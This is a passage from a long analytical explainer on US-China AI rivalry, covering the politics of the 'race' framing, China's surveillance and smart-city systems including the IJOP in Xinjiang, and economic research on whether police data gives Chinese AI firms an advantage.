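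Under the new definition, winning means having the most users, so selling American chips helps America win because each sale ties another customer to American software, while refusing to sell creates a customer for Huawei. Sacks therefore argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to build its own. Nvidia similarly said that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". People who expect a military contest reach the opposite conclusion. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* explains that they see even sales to neutral countries as risky, because the chips might be smuggled onwards.

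A middle position is to sell the American stack to the Gulf states and Southeast Asia while refusing to sell the best chips to China, and the Action Plan came close to this. The administration has gone back and forth on sales to China. In 2025 it required licences for the H20, a chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, which left Nvidia with a multibillion-dollar charge for unsold stock. It later allowed sales of the more powerful H200 under certain conditions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites the H200 decision as a sign that Washington has not raced consistently. That is right if the race is to AGI, but selling the H200 is consistent with a race for customers.

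The older view persists. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit forecasting group, was impressed by DeepSeek but wrote in *Why America Wins* that "it all comes down to compute". The group expected the White House to tighten the controls once officials there took an AI arms race more seriously.

### Who promoted the idea, and what they stood to gain

*When the Chips are Down* (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, traces the history of how the technology industry has used the race framing to advance a wide range of policies, from export controls to military partnerships and lighter regulation. One of the four wrote the Transformer history, which takes much of its material from this study.

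Defence contractors are the simplest case, because they have both promoted the idea of a race and won large contracts. Wang told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States, and his company, Scale AI, won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. Alex Karp of Palantir, a data analysis company, argued that either "we own AI" or China and Russia do, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

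OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its submission to the Action Plan and referred to it in every proposal, including one to relax copyright rules on training data. Investors and companies also used the idea of a race to oppose regulation. Shortly after publishing his essay, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion, mostly in energy, chips and data centres.

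But Anthropic used the race to argue for stricter chip controls, while Nvidia used it to argue against them. This counts against the idea that a single industry agenda produced the framing. The race looks more like an argument anyone in Washington could use, because, as Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer, you can get anything done there by attaching the word China to it.

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, offers some independent support. It found that industry witnesses often invoked rivalry between countries, and that several senators then took up the link between lightly regulated AI and American values. This doesn't show that the witnesses persuaded them, because senators had already been hearing about China's plan since 2017.

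Critics of the race narrative also have prior positions and financial ties. Ó hÉigeartaigh warned about the narrative in 2018, in work that *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) cites. Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also paid for work at CSET and the RAND Corporation, two of the institutions that Transformer says shaped Biden's policy. If the funding influenced the article, it did not do so in the obvious way, by making it favor those institutions.

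Promoters with something to gain, like the 2021 commissioners, can still be right. Palantir, for example, would want contracts whether or not China was catching up. Transformer accepts that some promoters are true believers with legitimate concerns, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which criticises the race framing, grants that national security is central to it, as well as commerce. Some advocates also have no evident commercial stake. They include Allison, despite the unnamed executive, and the historian Hal Brands, who holds that "the bedrock of stability in the AGI era is US advantage", according to Alnajar's review of a book Brands edited.

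People's motives matter most when the public has to trust them. The public couldn't check Altman's 2017 claim about a Chinese Manhattan Project, so it was reasonable to ask what he wanted. Motive matters less for the State Council's plan, which anyone could read, and for R1, which anyone could later download.

### What Chinese officials and state media say

Chinese officials mostly reject the race metaphor. In July 2026, Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should develop AI together and that none should give a "solo performance", according to Financial Express' *The battle for AI hegemony*. The speakers on ChinaTalk's podcast episode *Kimi and Xi* interpreted the speech's opening as a conciliatory gesture to the United States, and its middle as a long appeal to poorer countries where China wants influence.

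Beijing Review, a state-run magazine, published the fullest version of the argument after the Washington summit that September. The column, Edemilson Paraná's *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), is a signed opinion piece, not a government statement, though the editors presumably found it congenial. Paraná accepts that the rivalry is real but objects that AI depends on universities, supply chains and open-source software that cross borders. Paraná also argues that talking about a race can help create one, because if each side assumes that the other will exploit any restraint, speeding up looks rational to both. Paraná compares this to a security dilemma, with American restrictions pushing China towards self-reliance and Chinese advances then alarming Washington. Several Western critics make the same argument, some of them in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms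 Race* (2026).

Beijing has its own reasons to dislike the race metaphor, since Americans use it to justify chip controls that China wants removed. But Chinese state media also talk about which country is ahead. In February 2025 Xinhua celebrated DeepSeek's R1 model as having come out of nowhere to put China ahead of the United States. *Beyond Sputnik*, published by People's Daily Online in July 2026, listed China's breakthroughs in aerospace, quantum communications and hypersonic systems, then accused Western analysts of a "Cold War mentality" for calling DeepSeek's success a Sputnik moment.

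## What can China's surveillance and smart-city systems do?

Chinese police can pick a wanted person out of a crowd with a camera and follow a car across a city. In Xinjiang, they have used a database to help decide whom to detain. Local governments run separate systems of very uneven quality, many of which share little data, and no single system monitors everyone in China. Nearly all of these systems need a lot of people to act on what the software finds.

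Most of the evidence comes from procurement documents, police announcements and company brochures. These are useful, but a tender only shows that an agency wanted to buy something. *The party's AI*, a 2025 study by Ryan, Allen and colleagues for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, warns that officials and vendors both have a motive to exaggerate how advanced the technology is, and that some of their claims may be marketing or propaganda.

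### From the camera to the police officer

A typical system works roughly like this:

1. Cameras film streets, stations and the gates of housing compounds. Other sensors record number plates, identity cards at checkpoints, and the identifying codes of nearby phones.
2. A network carries the video to a local server or a police data centre. Newer cameras contain a chip that does some of the analysis on the spot, so less video has to travel.
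3. A data platform links the records, usually through each person's national identity number. An operator can then get from a face to a name, and from the name to a phone or a car.
4. Recognition software picks out the faces and number plates.
5. The software checks them against a watchlist. Fugitives are on it, but so are people whom the authorities consider politically troublesome.
6. If a match scores above a threshold that the operator has chosen, an alert appears in a command centre. Staff there look at the two pictures and decide whether to send anyone.
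7. An officer finds the person, checks their identity, and detains them or lets them go.

The Ministry of Public Security's newspaper described the whole sequence working in Hangzhou in 2020. The software matched a man on the street to a known fugitive, and officers arrested him within 17 minutes. This is the police's own success story, and it leaves out how many other people the system wrongly flagged that day, but it is technically plausible. Ryan and colleagues also point out that using the information to coordinate a response in real time is a separate problem, and harder than recognising a face.

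### Skynet, Sharp Eyes and the city brains

Skynet, which Ryan and colleagues date to 2011, is a national project to put cameras in major public gathering places. Sharp Eyes, which the government began in the mid-2010s, extended this to villages and small towns. Its name comes from a Maoist slogan, "the masses have sharp eyes", and in some places residents could watch the local cameras on their televisions or phones and report what they saw. Both are programmes rather than single computer systems. CSIS's *The AI-Surveillance Symbiosis in China*, which draws on almost 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, found that cities and lower-level governments buy most of the AI, and that local police agencies make many of the decisions.

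Nobody outside the Chinese government knows how many surveillance cameras China has, and perhaps nobody inside it does either. A People's Daily magazine put the number at 20 million in 2017. One report puts Skynet's total at 600 million. A 2020 study for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission gives a similar figure, 626 million, but as the number the Communist Party intended to deploy by 2020. Most outside estimates are in the hundreds of millions, according to Ryan and colleagues, and there is no official total to check them against.

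Part of the disagreement is probably about which cameras to count. Six hundred million cameras would mean one for every two or three people in China, which is hard to believe unless the figure includes those in shops, offices and private homes. The United States had an estimated 85 million cameras in 2021, or about one for every four people, and many of them were private. By these figures, the two countries are closer in cameras per person than most people would guess. They differ much more in police power, because the Chinese police answer only to the Party and face few meaningful legal checks.

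A "city brain" is a platform that combines data from many city departments. Alibaba built the best-known one in Hangzhou, its home city. It tracks more than 1,000 traffic lights and, in a pilot programme, reduced congestion and helped clear the way for emergency vehicles, according to an article carried by NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The Hangzhou police have their own city brain, which made the 17-minute arrest possible.

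Shanghai's Pudong district closely combines city management with surveillance. Its city brain, launched in 2018, tracks 150 "vital signs", including emergency calls, the number of park visitors and waste-disposal violations. Western media reported in 2021 that it had access to at least 290,000 cameras. Individual towns have their own platforms under the district system. In a 2023 tender, one town sought software to spot illegally parked cars and unlicensed street vendors, and to raise an alarm when a crowd forms. The tender did not specify which crowds, so the alarm could help prevent a crush at a festival or break up a protest.

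### Why most alerts can be wrong

Even very accurate software can produce mostly false alerts when it looks for something rare. The following example uses invented numbers to keep the arithmetic simple.

Suppose that a city's cameras scan 10 million faces a day, and that the software wrongly matches one innocent face in every 100,000 to someone on the watchlist. That produces 100 false alerts a day. Suppose also that 50 wanted people pass the cameras, and that the software catches 90% of them, or 45. The command centre therefore gets 145 alerts, of which 45 are right:

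45 ÷ (45 + 100) ≈ 31%

More than two-thirds of the alerts identify the wrong person, although the software wrongly flags only 0.001% of innocent faces. This is because it scans far more innocent faces than wanted ones.

Officers have to check all 145 alerts to separate the 45 correct matches from the 100 false ones. If two officers spend half an hour on each alert, the work takes 145 officer-hours a day, or about 18 eight-hour shifts, which a large city can staff. Suppose the police then lower the threshold to catch 48 of the 50 wanted people instead of 45, and false matches rise to one in 10,000. The system now produces 1,048 alerts a day, of which fewer than 5% are correct. Checking them takes about 131 shifts, roughly seven times the labour, to catch three more people.

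The length of the watchlist matters even more. The political scientist Minxin Pei told WBUR (2024) that, by his estimate, the Chinese authorities watch about 15 million people, or about 1% of the population. If 1% of the faces in the example belonged to people on the list, the software would produce 90,000 correct alerts a day. It would also produce many more false ones, because a longer list gives strangers more chances to resemble somebody on it. No police force could send officers to follow up every alert, so it would have to ignore most of them or store them in case they became useful later.

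NIST draws a similar distinction when explaining its tests. Software that lets people board an aircraft needs a strict threshold because false matches must be rare and staff seldom step in, whereas detectives working on a past crime can look through a list of possible matches themselves. Hong Kong's police switched on face recognition across their camera network in November 2026, and CNA's *Hong Kong rolls out AI facial recognition across CCTV network* (2026) lists tracking criminal suspects among its uses. The force told state media that officers would still review whatever the system flags and use other methods before acting (Zhao, 2026, *Hong Kong’s AI-powered surveillance camera network also safeguards national security*).

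### How good is the software?

The best public evidence on accuracy comes from NIST, which tests face recognition programs that companies around the world choose to submit. In the "one-to-many" test, the program searches for one face among millions, as police do. In the "one-to-one" test, it checks whether two photographs show the same person, as a passport gate does.

Chinese companies have done very well in NIST's facial recognition tests. SenseTime and CloudWalk topped the 2022 leaderboard for one-to-many matching (searching a database for one person's face), according to Biometric Update's *Top performing developers steady in updated NIST facial recognition 1:N test results*. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* reported that they still led several categories in 2023, though the French company Idemia correctly matched 99.88% of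 faces in a mugshot test with 12 million people on file.

The most recent results are more mixed. In March 2026 CloudWalk was still among the most accurate of more than 350 programs in the one-to-one test, as were Paravision, an American company, and Innovatrics, a Slovak one, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. In August IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it had come first in most of the one-to-many tests, including every mugshot test. This is the company's own claim, but the test is run by the government and its results are published. The US intelligence agencies' description of Chinese firms as world leaders in image recognition fit the 2022 results well, but by 2026 Chinese firms looked more like members of a leading group.

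These tests also overstate how well everyone's software works in practice. The 2018 one-to-many test mainly used 26.6 million reasonably well-controlled photographs of 12.3 million people (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, 2018). Street cameras capture faces at bad angles, in the rain and behind masks. The programs in the 2019 edition of NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* were prototypes from companies' laboratories, so a county police station might have older and worse software.

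The AI City Challenge is closer to ordinary smart-city work. Teams compete at tasks such as counting cars at a junction or spotting a crash on a motorway. American teams did best in the early years, but Chinese companies won three of the four contests in 2020, and Chinese companies and universities took first and second place in all five in 2021. Alibaba and Baidu were the main winners. John Garofolo, a NIST official involved in the competition, noticed fewer American teams in 2021, so that year's results may partly reflect lower American participation. The results, now five years old, show that Chinese engineers were excellent at this work in 2021, but they are very weak evidence of whether the average Chinese city had working software.

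### Xinjiang

The Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) is fairly simple software, but it is the most important case because the authorities have used it in the mass detention of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang, a region in north-western China.

Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* describes how the system works, drawing on a copy the organisation obtained of the mobile app that connects officials to the IJOP. Cure53, a German security company, reverse engineered the app to find out what officials were instructed to do. The central system gathers data from cameras, checkpoints, phones and housing compounds' visitor records. Officials add more during home visits, including people's blood type and the colour of their car.

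When the system flags something as abnormal, it sends an officer an "investigative mission". Triggers include using a phone registered to someone else, using more electricity than normal, and leaving one's registered area without permission. The app also lists 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp. The officer visits the person or their relatives, fills in a form about the person's family, phone and contacts abroad, and records whether the person seems suspicious.

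Much of the system appears to run on simple rules, such as investigating any driver who is not the car's registered owner. Human Rights Watch concluded that the system may be less sophisticated than the authorities advertise. Many of the behaviours on the app's lists have no clear connection to terrorism, although the government describes its campaign in Xinjiang as counter-terrorism.

Human Rights Watch never logged in to the app, so it could see the instructions but not the results. Some results appear in a leaked police bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019 as part of the China Cables. In one week of June 2017, the IJOP flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious. The authorities sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", meaning the camps, and criminally detained another 706. In 2022 the United Nations human rights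 office concluded that China's detention of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang may amount to crimes against humanity.

Police officers in the illustrative city catch the software's mistakes, a safeguard that barely existed in Xinjiang. According to Ryan and colleagues, early versions of the IJOP wrongly classified some people as high-risk, and police had orders to follow it without question. Accuracy matters much less to a police force that is allowed to detain people for having certain apps.

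The system also took an enormous amount of work. Starting in 2014, Xinjiang sent 200,000 officials from government agencies, state companies and public institutions to visit and monitor residents. One official complained that colleagues had worked so hard to keep up with the IJOP that their eyes were red. The app scored officials on how well they completed their tasks, and officials whom the authorities considered disloyal risked detention themselves.

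### The national citizen score

China does not give every citizen a single score based on their behaviour, though many people came to believe in the late 2010s that it did or soon would. In 2018 US Vice President Mike Pence warned that China's rulers wanted to control "virtually every facet of human life" by 2020 through a "Social Credit Score".

China's social credit system, which the State Council outlined in 2014, is a loose collection of records and blacklists, many of them about companies. The best-known list covers people who have defied a court order, usually to pay a debt, and can stop them from buying plane or high-speed train tickets. Some cities have tried awarding points for good behaviour. Ant, an Alibaba affiliate, runs a commercial score called Sesame Credit, which foreign journalists often confused with the government's plans.

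Some narrower scores do exist. Prosecutors in Shanghai use software that assesses how dangerous a suspect is and helps them decide between arrest and release. Two academics with inside access found that it drew on more than 50 variables, including the suspect's occupation, assets and credit history. The prosecutors did not tell defendants how it worked.

### Old cameras and unpaid bills

In 2020 China reportedly had nearly 800 smart-city pilots, including some still in planning. A study for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission found many successes, but also doubts about whether cities could keep the projects going and a shortage of accurate information on what they had built. It also reported that agencies did not share enough data, and that different places had bought equipment that was hard to connect or upgrade. Smart-city projects have disappointed outside China too.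 Columbus, Ohio, won a $50 million federal grant to build the smart city of the future and never quite delivered it.

The 2017 version of the IJOP app suggests that the system was not connected to police systems elsewhere in China. When somebody in Xinjiang "goes off-grid", the investigating official can choose "has left Xinjiang" from a menu, but a connected system should already have had that information. Data sharing may have improved since. In 2021, for instance, Guangdong launched a portal for the recognition of identity cards and household records across the wider region around Hong Kong and Macao, which is also useful to the police, according to the Journal of Democracy. But collecting data has generally been easier than using it. *Smart policing with Chinese characters*, a newsletter by netaskari, reports that Chinese police have long had more data than they could process.

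Money is another problem. *China overhauls world's biggest surveillance network with advanced AI*, a Financial Times investigation (Olcott, 2026), describes ageing hardware and fragmented software. Many of the cameras date from the mid-2010s and have been exposed to years of heat and humidity. New AI cameras cost up to three times as much as old ones, and some local governments have paid late or not at all. Hikvision announced in 2024 that it was pulling out of five contracts in Xinjiang, and a person with direct knowledge blamed payment problems.

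Analysts estimate that China spent 300 billion yuan on the first generation of equipment. By contrast, the 12 recent tenders that Olcott examined had budgets of about 1 million to 10 million yuan per district. At those prices, cities are adding AI to the equipment they already have. Some keep the old cameras and replace only the servers that collect the video.

### Police and informants

Minxin Pei argues that outsiders pay too much attention to China's surveillance technology. According to the Hoover Institution's summary of his 2024 book *The Sentinel State*, local yearbooks show that Chinese surveillance relies mainly on close coordination between security agencies, a large network of informants and labour-intensive methods.

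China's official secret police force is small for the country's population. In The Diplomat's *The Sentinel State* (2024), Pei puts the domestic security service at about 100,000 agents, alongside around 2 million uniformed police. East Germany's Stasi had 91,000 full-time officers for a far smaller population, and the same ratio would give China 8.4 million. China compensates by focusing on particular people and places and by getting others to watch them. A police gazette from Shaanxi province, which Pei discusses in China Books Review's *Surveillance State* (2024), suggests that about 10% of police-run informants infiltrate criminal gangs, dissident groups and underground churches, while about 40% watch places such as libraries, railway stations and shopping malls. One province's gazette is weak evidence for the whole country, though such documents are rare.

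Two findings suggest that technology matters more than this implies. During the 2022 protests against Covid-19 lockdowns, police visited the homes of protesters who had covered their faces and never spoken to an officer. Informants alone could hardly have identified strangers in a crowd so quickly, and phone tracking is a likely explanation. The economists David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, whose research CSIS describes, found that places that had bought face recognition for public security later had less unrest than otherwise expected. Places that bought none for policing showed no such effect, even if they bought AI for other purposes.

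However, Yang and Yuchtman also found that after unrest, local governments bought more high-resolution cameras and moved more police into desk jobs, probably to watch the screens, so it is hard to say how much of the effect came from the software. Pei's view and theirs are compatible if cameras mainly make police and informants more productive. That would also fit the arithmetic of false matches, since officers still have plenty to do even with better software.

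### What large AI models have added

Until recently, police needed a picture of a person to search for them in video. Hikvision's latest products also accept a typed description, such as "a woman wearing a red hat", and retrieve matching footage. The idea dates back to at least 2021, when the AI City Challenge asked teams to find vehicles from written descriptions, but police can now buy products that use it. Olcott reports that forces using the new systems, notably in Hangzhou, save a lot of time.

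The push began in 2024, after a series of violent attacks in public, when the minister of public security told police to upgrade their equipment and move towards predicting crime. DeepSeek's R1 then gave local governments a capable model that they could run on their own computers. Hangzhou announced in February 2025 that its city brain had adopted R1, and many police departments made similar announcements. Not all of these uses are surveillance. Shenzhen put R1 on its government cloud the same month, and Shenzhen Government Online emphasised round-the-clock answers to residents' questions. Police use DeepSeek to write reports as well as to analyse surveillance data, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*.

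Vendors promise much more. Companies at a police equipment fair in Beijing told Zhang (2026), in *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states*, that their cameras could measure suspects' vital signs and even their core motivation. A manager at the speech recognition company iFlytek said that its software could tell when a caller was hinting at a crime, according to The New York Times' *China’s Security State Sells an A.I. Dream*. The evidence behind such claims varies a lot:

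| Claimed ability | Who makes the claim | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Finding video from a typed description | Hikvision, and industry executives speaking of Hangzhou | On sale and in use, with accuracy unknown |
| Detecting abnormal behaviour with 175 new cameras | A tender from Yaodu, a town in Sichuan | The town budgeted 900,000 yuan for it |
| Analysing suspects' movements with DeepSeek | Police in Weiyuan County, Gansu | The police say that they have it |
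| Predicting prisoners' behaviour with DeepSeek | Fujian's prison administration | The prisons say that they are building it |
| Recognising hints of a crime in emergency calls | iFlytek | A sales claim |
| Reading a suspect's core motivation | Vendors at the Beijing fair | A sales claim, and a very doubtful one |

Ryan and colleagues judged in December 2025 that city brains were still at a fairly early stage in using generative AI, and that its main value probably lay in handling large amounts of data and helping officials act quickly. Anthropic, by contrast, has warned that China could greatly expand AI surveillance by 2028 if the gap in compute keeps closing, according to The Decoder's *China turns its aging camera network into an AI-powered mass surveillance apparatus*. This forecast comes from a company that wants stricter chip controls, but it could still be right.

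Text search reduces the hours that police spend watching old footage, but predictive alerts could add to their work. The new systems can raise an alarm when a crowd builds up, or when somebody lingers by a bridge, in case they are suicidal. Most people who linger by bridges are not suicidal. Unless the software is extraordinarily good at identifying those who are, police will have many more alerts to check, and a smaller share of them will be right.

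## Does mass surveillance give China an advantage in AI?

People often argue that mass surveillance gives China an advantage in AI because footage could help a company train better software even if it never helps the police catch anybody. The Chinese state films its people and pays companies to analyse the footage. The companies use the data and the money to improve their software, which they also sell to shops, banks and foreign customers. In the more ambitious version of the argument, the benefit eventually extends to the kinds of AI that matter most for national power.

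In 2019 the founder of a leading Chinese AI company called government data "the biggest source of data for AI firms like us". The best evidence on whether this data gives China an advantage comes from a small group of economists, who argue in an article for VoxChina that the state contributes to China's leadership in AI by collecting data and giving companies access to it.

### Police contracts and new software

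Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, tested whether police data helps companies make commercial products. They matched a list of 7,837 Chinese face recognition companies with the finance ministry's database of government contracts, and found 28,023 public security contracts involving those companies. Chinese companies have to register new software and major upgrades with a ministry, so the economists could count what each company released before and after its first police contract. They labelled 13,000 products by hand according to the intended customer, and trained a program to label the rest.

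The researchers could not see how much footage each company received, so they counted the high-resolution cameras that the government had already bought in each prefecture, an administrative area that usually covers a city and its surroundings. A contract counted as data-rich if its prefecture had more cameras per person than the median when the police awarded the contract, and as data-scarce if it had fewer. The researchers used cameras per person because face recognition software improves more when it is trained on repeated images of the same people.

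A company that wins a police contract gets money, prestige and connections as well as data. To isolate the data, the economists compared two groups of companies that had all won police contracts, looking at how much each group's output rose after the first one. Over three years, and after adjusting for trends across the industry, companies with data-scarce contracts released 5.8 more commercial products than before. Those with data-rich contracts released 7.7 more:

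7.7 − 5.8 = 1.9

These 1.9 extra products equal about 20% of the companies' commercial releases before their contracts. The companies also released 2.9 extra government software products, equal to 52% of their government releases before the contracts.

Most of the increase therefore occurred even where cameras were scarce. Supplying the police may matter more than the footage. However, the 5.8 figure is less reliable as a measure of cause and effect, because companies that win contracts may have been about to grow anyway.

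The companies with data-rich contracts were also bigger to begin with, averaging $35 million in capital against $20 million for the others, and had released more software. The method accounts for fixed differences like these, and the two groups' output had not been diverging before the contracts. The result also held when the economists left out Beijing and Shanghai, ignored contracts from a company's home province, or adjusted for contract value and local incomes.

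The measurements are a bigger worry. Cameras per person are a proxy for data that nobody observed. A count of products gives a minor app the same weight as a breakthrough, although the result also held for major releases alone. The labelling program identified the intended customer correctly only 72% of the time, which would probably obscure a real effect more than create a false one. The estimate is also imprecise, with a range of about 0.8 to 2.9 products.

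### Unrest and the demand for face recognition

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) then examined why the police were buying. They collected 9,267 incidents of local unrest between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database that software compiles from news reports around the world. Only about a quarter were protests. The rest were public demands, such as for a change of policy, and threats, such as to start a boycott.

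When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation), police purchases of face recognition rose by 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter, or very roughly 0.7 of a contract for every 18 extra incidents. Purchases were only slightly higher just before the unrest, so the police seem to have been reacting to it.

Something else, such as a local economic boom, could have caused both the unrest and the purchases. The economists therefore looked for unrest that arose more or less by chance because of the weather. Weather affects whether people take to the streets, but it is not much of a reason to buy face recognition. An algorithm picked the best predictors of unrest from 18 weather measurements, their combinations, and whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China on the same day. When the economists used only the unrest that these factors predicted,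 the estimated effect grew to between 0.35 and 0.38.

This larger figure is fragile. The algorithm divides the data at random, and when the economists repeated the analysis with 100 different divisions, the median effect was 0.24. Weather also predicted unrest poorly unless they combined it with unrest elsewhere. But 0.24 is close to the simpler estimate, so the finding that police buy face recognition after unrest looks fairly solid.

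Beraja and colleagues tested whether the purchases worked by looking at unrest in prefectures during weather that usually brings it. Where police had accumulated one standard deviation more face recognition, such weather had about a quarter less effect on unrest. High-resolution cameras alone did not reduce the effect, but cameras and software together cut it by about half. Purchases by hospitals, schools and other public bodies had no significant effect, which suggests that the police software was not simply a sign of a modern, well-run prefecture.

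The evidence on later unrest is weaker than the evidence on purchases. Although the weather was close to random, the purchases were not, and a worried local government may have taken other steps at the same time. The economists checked whether extra police hiring or officials' hopes of promotion explained the result, and found that neither did. It would be much harder to count informants, on whom Minxin Pei thinks Chinese surveillance mainly relies. The result is also only borderline statistically significant in the basic version of the analysis, though it becomes stronger after adjusting for population.

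Reported unrest could also fall because less of it reaches the news. The economists reply that Chinese censors have generally not targeted news of local unrest, and that they found similar patterns for protests, demands and threats, which differ in political sensitivity. Their answer is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out that police who can identify protesters also frighten people out of talking to journalists.

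### What the companies gained

Beraja and colleagues classified a police contract as politically motivated if the prefecture had above-median unrest in the previous quarter. They inferred the motive from this timing because contracts don't include one. Two years after winning their first such contract, companies had released about 10 more products than expected, an increase of 49%, and about five of those 10 were commercial.

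The gain of 10 products reflects everything that comes with a contract in a restive place, so the economists also compared these companies with others that had won non-police contracts in similar places. The police suppliers still released 9.8 more products. When the economists adjusted for company and contract size, however, the gap shrank to 4.0, which could be due to chance. They consider this adjustment too strict because money is one of the ways a contract helps a company. When they used the weather to predict unrest, the adjusted gap was 4.1 and statistically significant. Four products is probably a safer estimate of the gain than 10.

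The police suppliers were also 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting. But exports were rare, with 176 deals across all 7,837 companies. The economists examined the export trade in a separate study.

Police demand therefore probably helps Chinese face recognition companies develop and sell more products, but it is less clear that it makes them better than foreign companies. When the economists wrote *AI-tocracy*, Chinese companies held the top four places in NIST's ranking of face recognition accuracy. By 2026 French, American and Slovak companies were among the leaders too, without a surveillance state like China's to supply them. Police footage may have helped Chinese companies reach the top quickly, but other companies got there by other means.

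The mechanism does not require an authoritarian government either. Beraja and colleagues give the example of Amazon, which signed a contract with Britain's National Health Service for AI medical services and could use what it learned from health records in its commercial products. The economists are also more careful than some people who cite them, and write in *AI-tocracy* that they do not take their findings to mean that Chinese AI innovation comes mainly from political repression.

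### From faces to language models

The contracts in both studies end in 2019, three years before ChatGPT, and most of the companies that won them are not now building frontier models. Alibaba is an exception, since it built Hangzhou's city brain and also develops the Qwen language models. It would be a good case for testing whether work on the city brain contributed to the language models, but neither study does this.

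Surveillance could even have held back Chinese work on language AI. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2021) warned in *Data-intensive innovation and the State*, an earlier version of their first study, that a surveillance state's demand for AI may distort innovation and divert resources from other uses. CSIS suggests that Beijing's preference for cameras and sensors may have left less public money for language, and notes that Chinese programs did worse on language than on faces in contests in 2020 and 2021. *AI-tocracy* found no sign that police work crowded out commercial face recognition, but it had no data on other fields of AI.

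Zilan Qian, a researcher at GovAI who studies Chinese AI, makes the most direct case against a Chinese data advantage. Her argument depends on how developers train language models. During pre-training, the model learns to predict text from an enormous general collection, mostly from the internet. During post-training, developers train the model in particular skills, such as fixing software, using a system that rewards good results.

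Qian points out that Chinese and American developers pre-train on largely the same, mostly Western, internet. Only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese. Platforms such as WeChat block the programs other companies use to collect web pages, and Chinese companies have little incentive to exchange data with each other. A police force could in theory give developers its video archive, but street footage contains very little information about subjects such as contract law or programming.

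Meanwhile, the leading developers have put much more of their effort into post-training. Qian cites estimates that post-training took up about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and would reach 55% by late 2026, while pre-training's share would fall from 67% to 7%. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI used post-training to improve its models for 18 months without replacing the pre-trained model beneath them. OpenAI has since fixed its problems with pre-training, so general data may become more important again. Even then, most of that data would come from the internet, which developers in both countries can access.

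Post-training data is different because somebody has to make it. Dagher (2026), in *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, describes the main product, a simulated workplace where a model practises a job. The maker has to build the software the model will use, write the tasks, and create a way to check the results. A realistic copy of an office messaging program costs around $300,000. For one recent set of tests, the American company Mercor hired 256 bankers, lawyers, consultants and other professionals, who each spent five to ten days building imitation firms.

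By one count, four American companies have more than 75% of this market. The six biggest Chinese developers reportedly pay American data companies over $500 million a year, and an American researcher who visited most of the leading Chinese laboratories in 2026 found "almost no data industry" comparable to America's. Chinese developers would hardly be spending so much on American data if surveillance had given them the data they needed.

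Dagher wants Washington to ban these sales, and so has a reason to stress how valuable American data is. But Qian, who thinks Americans worry too much about losing to China, also thinks the Chinese industry is at a very early stage. Their agreement is stronger evidence because they want different things from American policy. The industry will not stay at that stage forever, though, and China's commerce ministry has reportedly consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about restricting transfers of their key training data abroad, so it presumably thinks some of that data is worth protecting.

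### Robots and the physical world

The best reply to Qian is that some AI systems have to do more than process language. A robot or a driverless car has to predict how people and objects move, and video and sensor data, which China has a lot of, may be much more useful for that than text. If the next important models act in the physical world, data that does little for a chatbot could become valuable.

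*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, makes a version of this argument. Chinese developers release cheap open models, and factories, warehouses and robot makers use them. Their machines then produce data about real tasks, which developers can use to improve the next models. China has designated data as a factor of production, like land or labour, and lets companies list it as an asset in their accounts. American chip controls do little to stop this "physical loop", because running a model in a factory takes much less compute than training a frontier model.

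This is plausible, but the evidence is much weaker than for face recognition. Luong's statement that industrial data "may compound into advantages" is a forecast. Luong offers no equivalent to the comparison of data-rich and data-scarce contracts, which was used to estimate how much the extra data helped.

The argument also relies mostly on data from factories, and police cameras are a poor substitute. A robot that has to pick up a glass needs to learn how hard to grip it and what happens when it slips, and a camera on a lamp post records neither. City cameras could be more useful for driverless cars, since they show how drivers and pedestrians behave at junctions, but a car also needs to learn from the view through its own windscreen.

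American companies can collect video too. Nvidia's Cosmos, a video model meant to represent the physical world, tops Luong's list of the 2025 models with the most training data. It was trained on 9,000 trillion tokens, the small units into which developers divide data. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, the leading Chinese model on this measure, used 36 trillion. The comparison overstates Nvidia's lead, because video produces far more tokens than text does, and Luong treats Cosmos as an outlier. But Nvidia trained Cosmos without a national network of police cameras. If China does gain a data advantage in robotics, it will more likely come from its factories than from its surveillance.

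## Do Chinese surveillance exports spread authoritarian rule?

Chinese surveillance technology probably helps existing authoritarian governments control their people. There is much less evidence that it turns democracies into autocracies, or that Beijing makes its customers copy its form of rule. American politicians have tended to assume that these exports do spread China's form of rule. Adam Schiff, then chair of the House intelligence committee, told a 2019 hearing that they help countries "emulate Beijing's model of social and political control" (quoted in Greitens 2020, *Dealing with Demand for China’s Global Surveillance Exports*).

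### How a safe-city sale works

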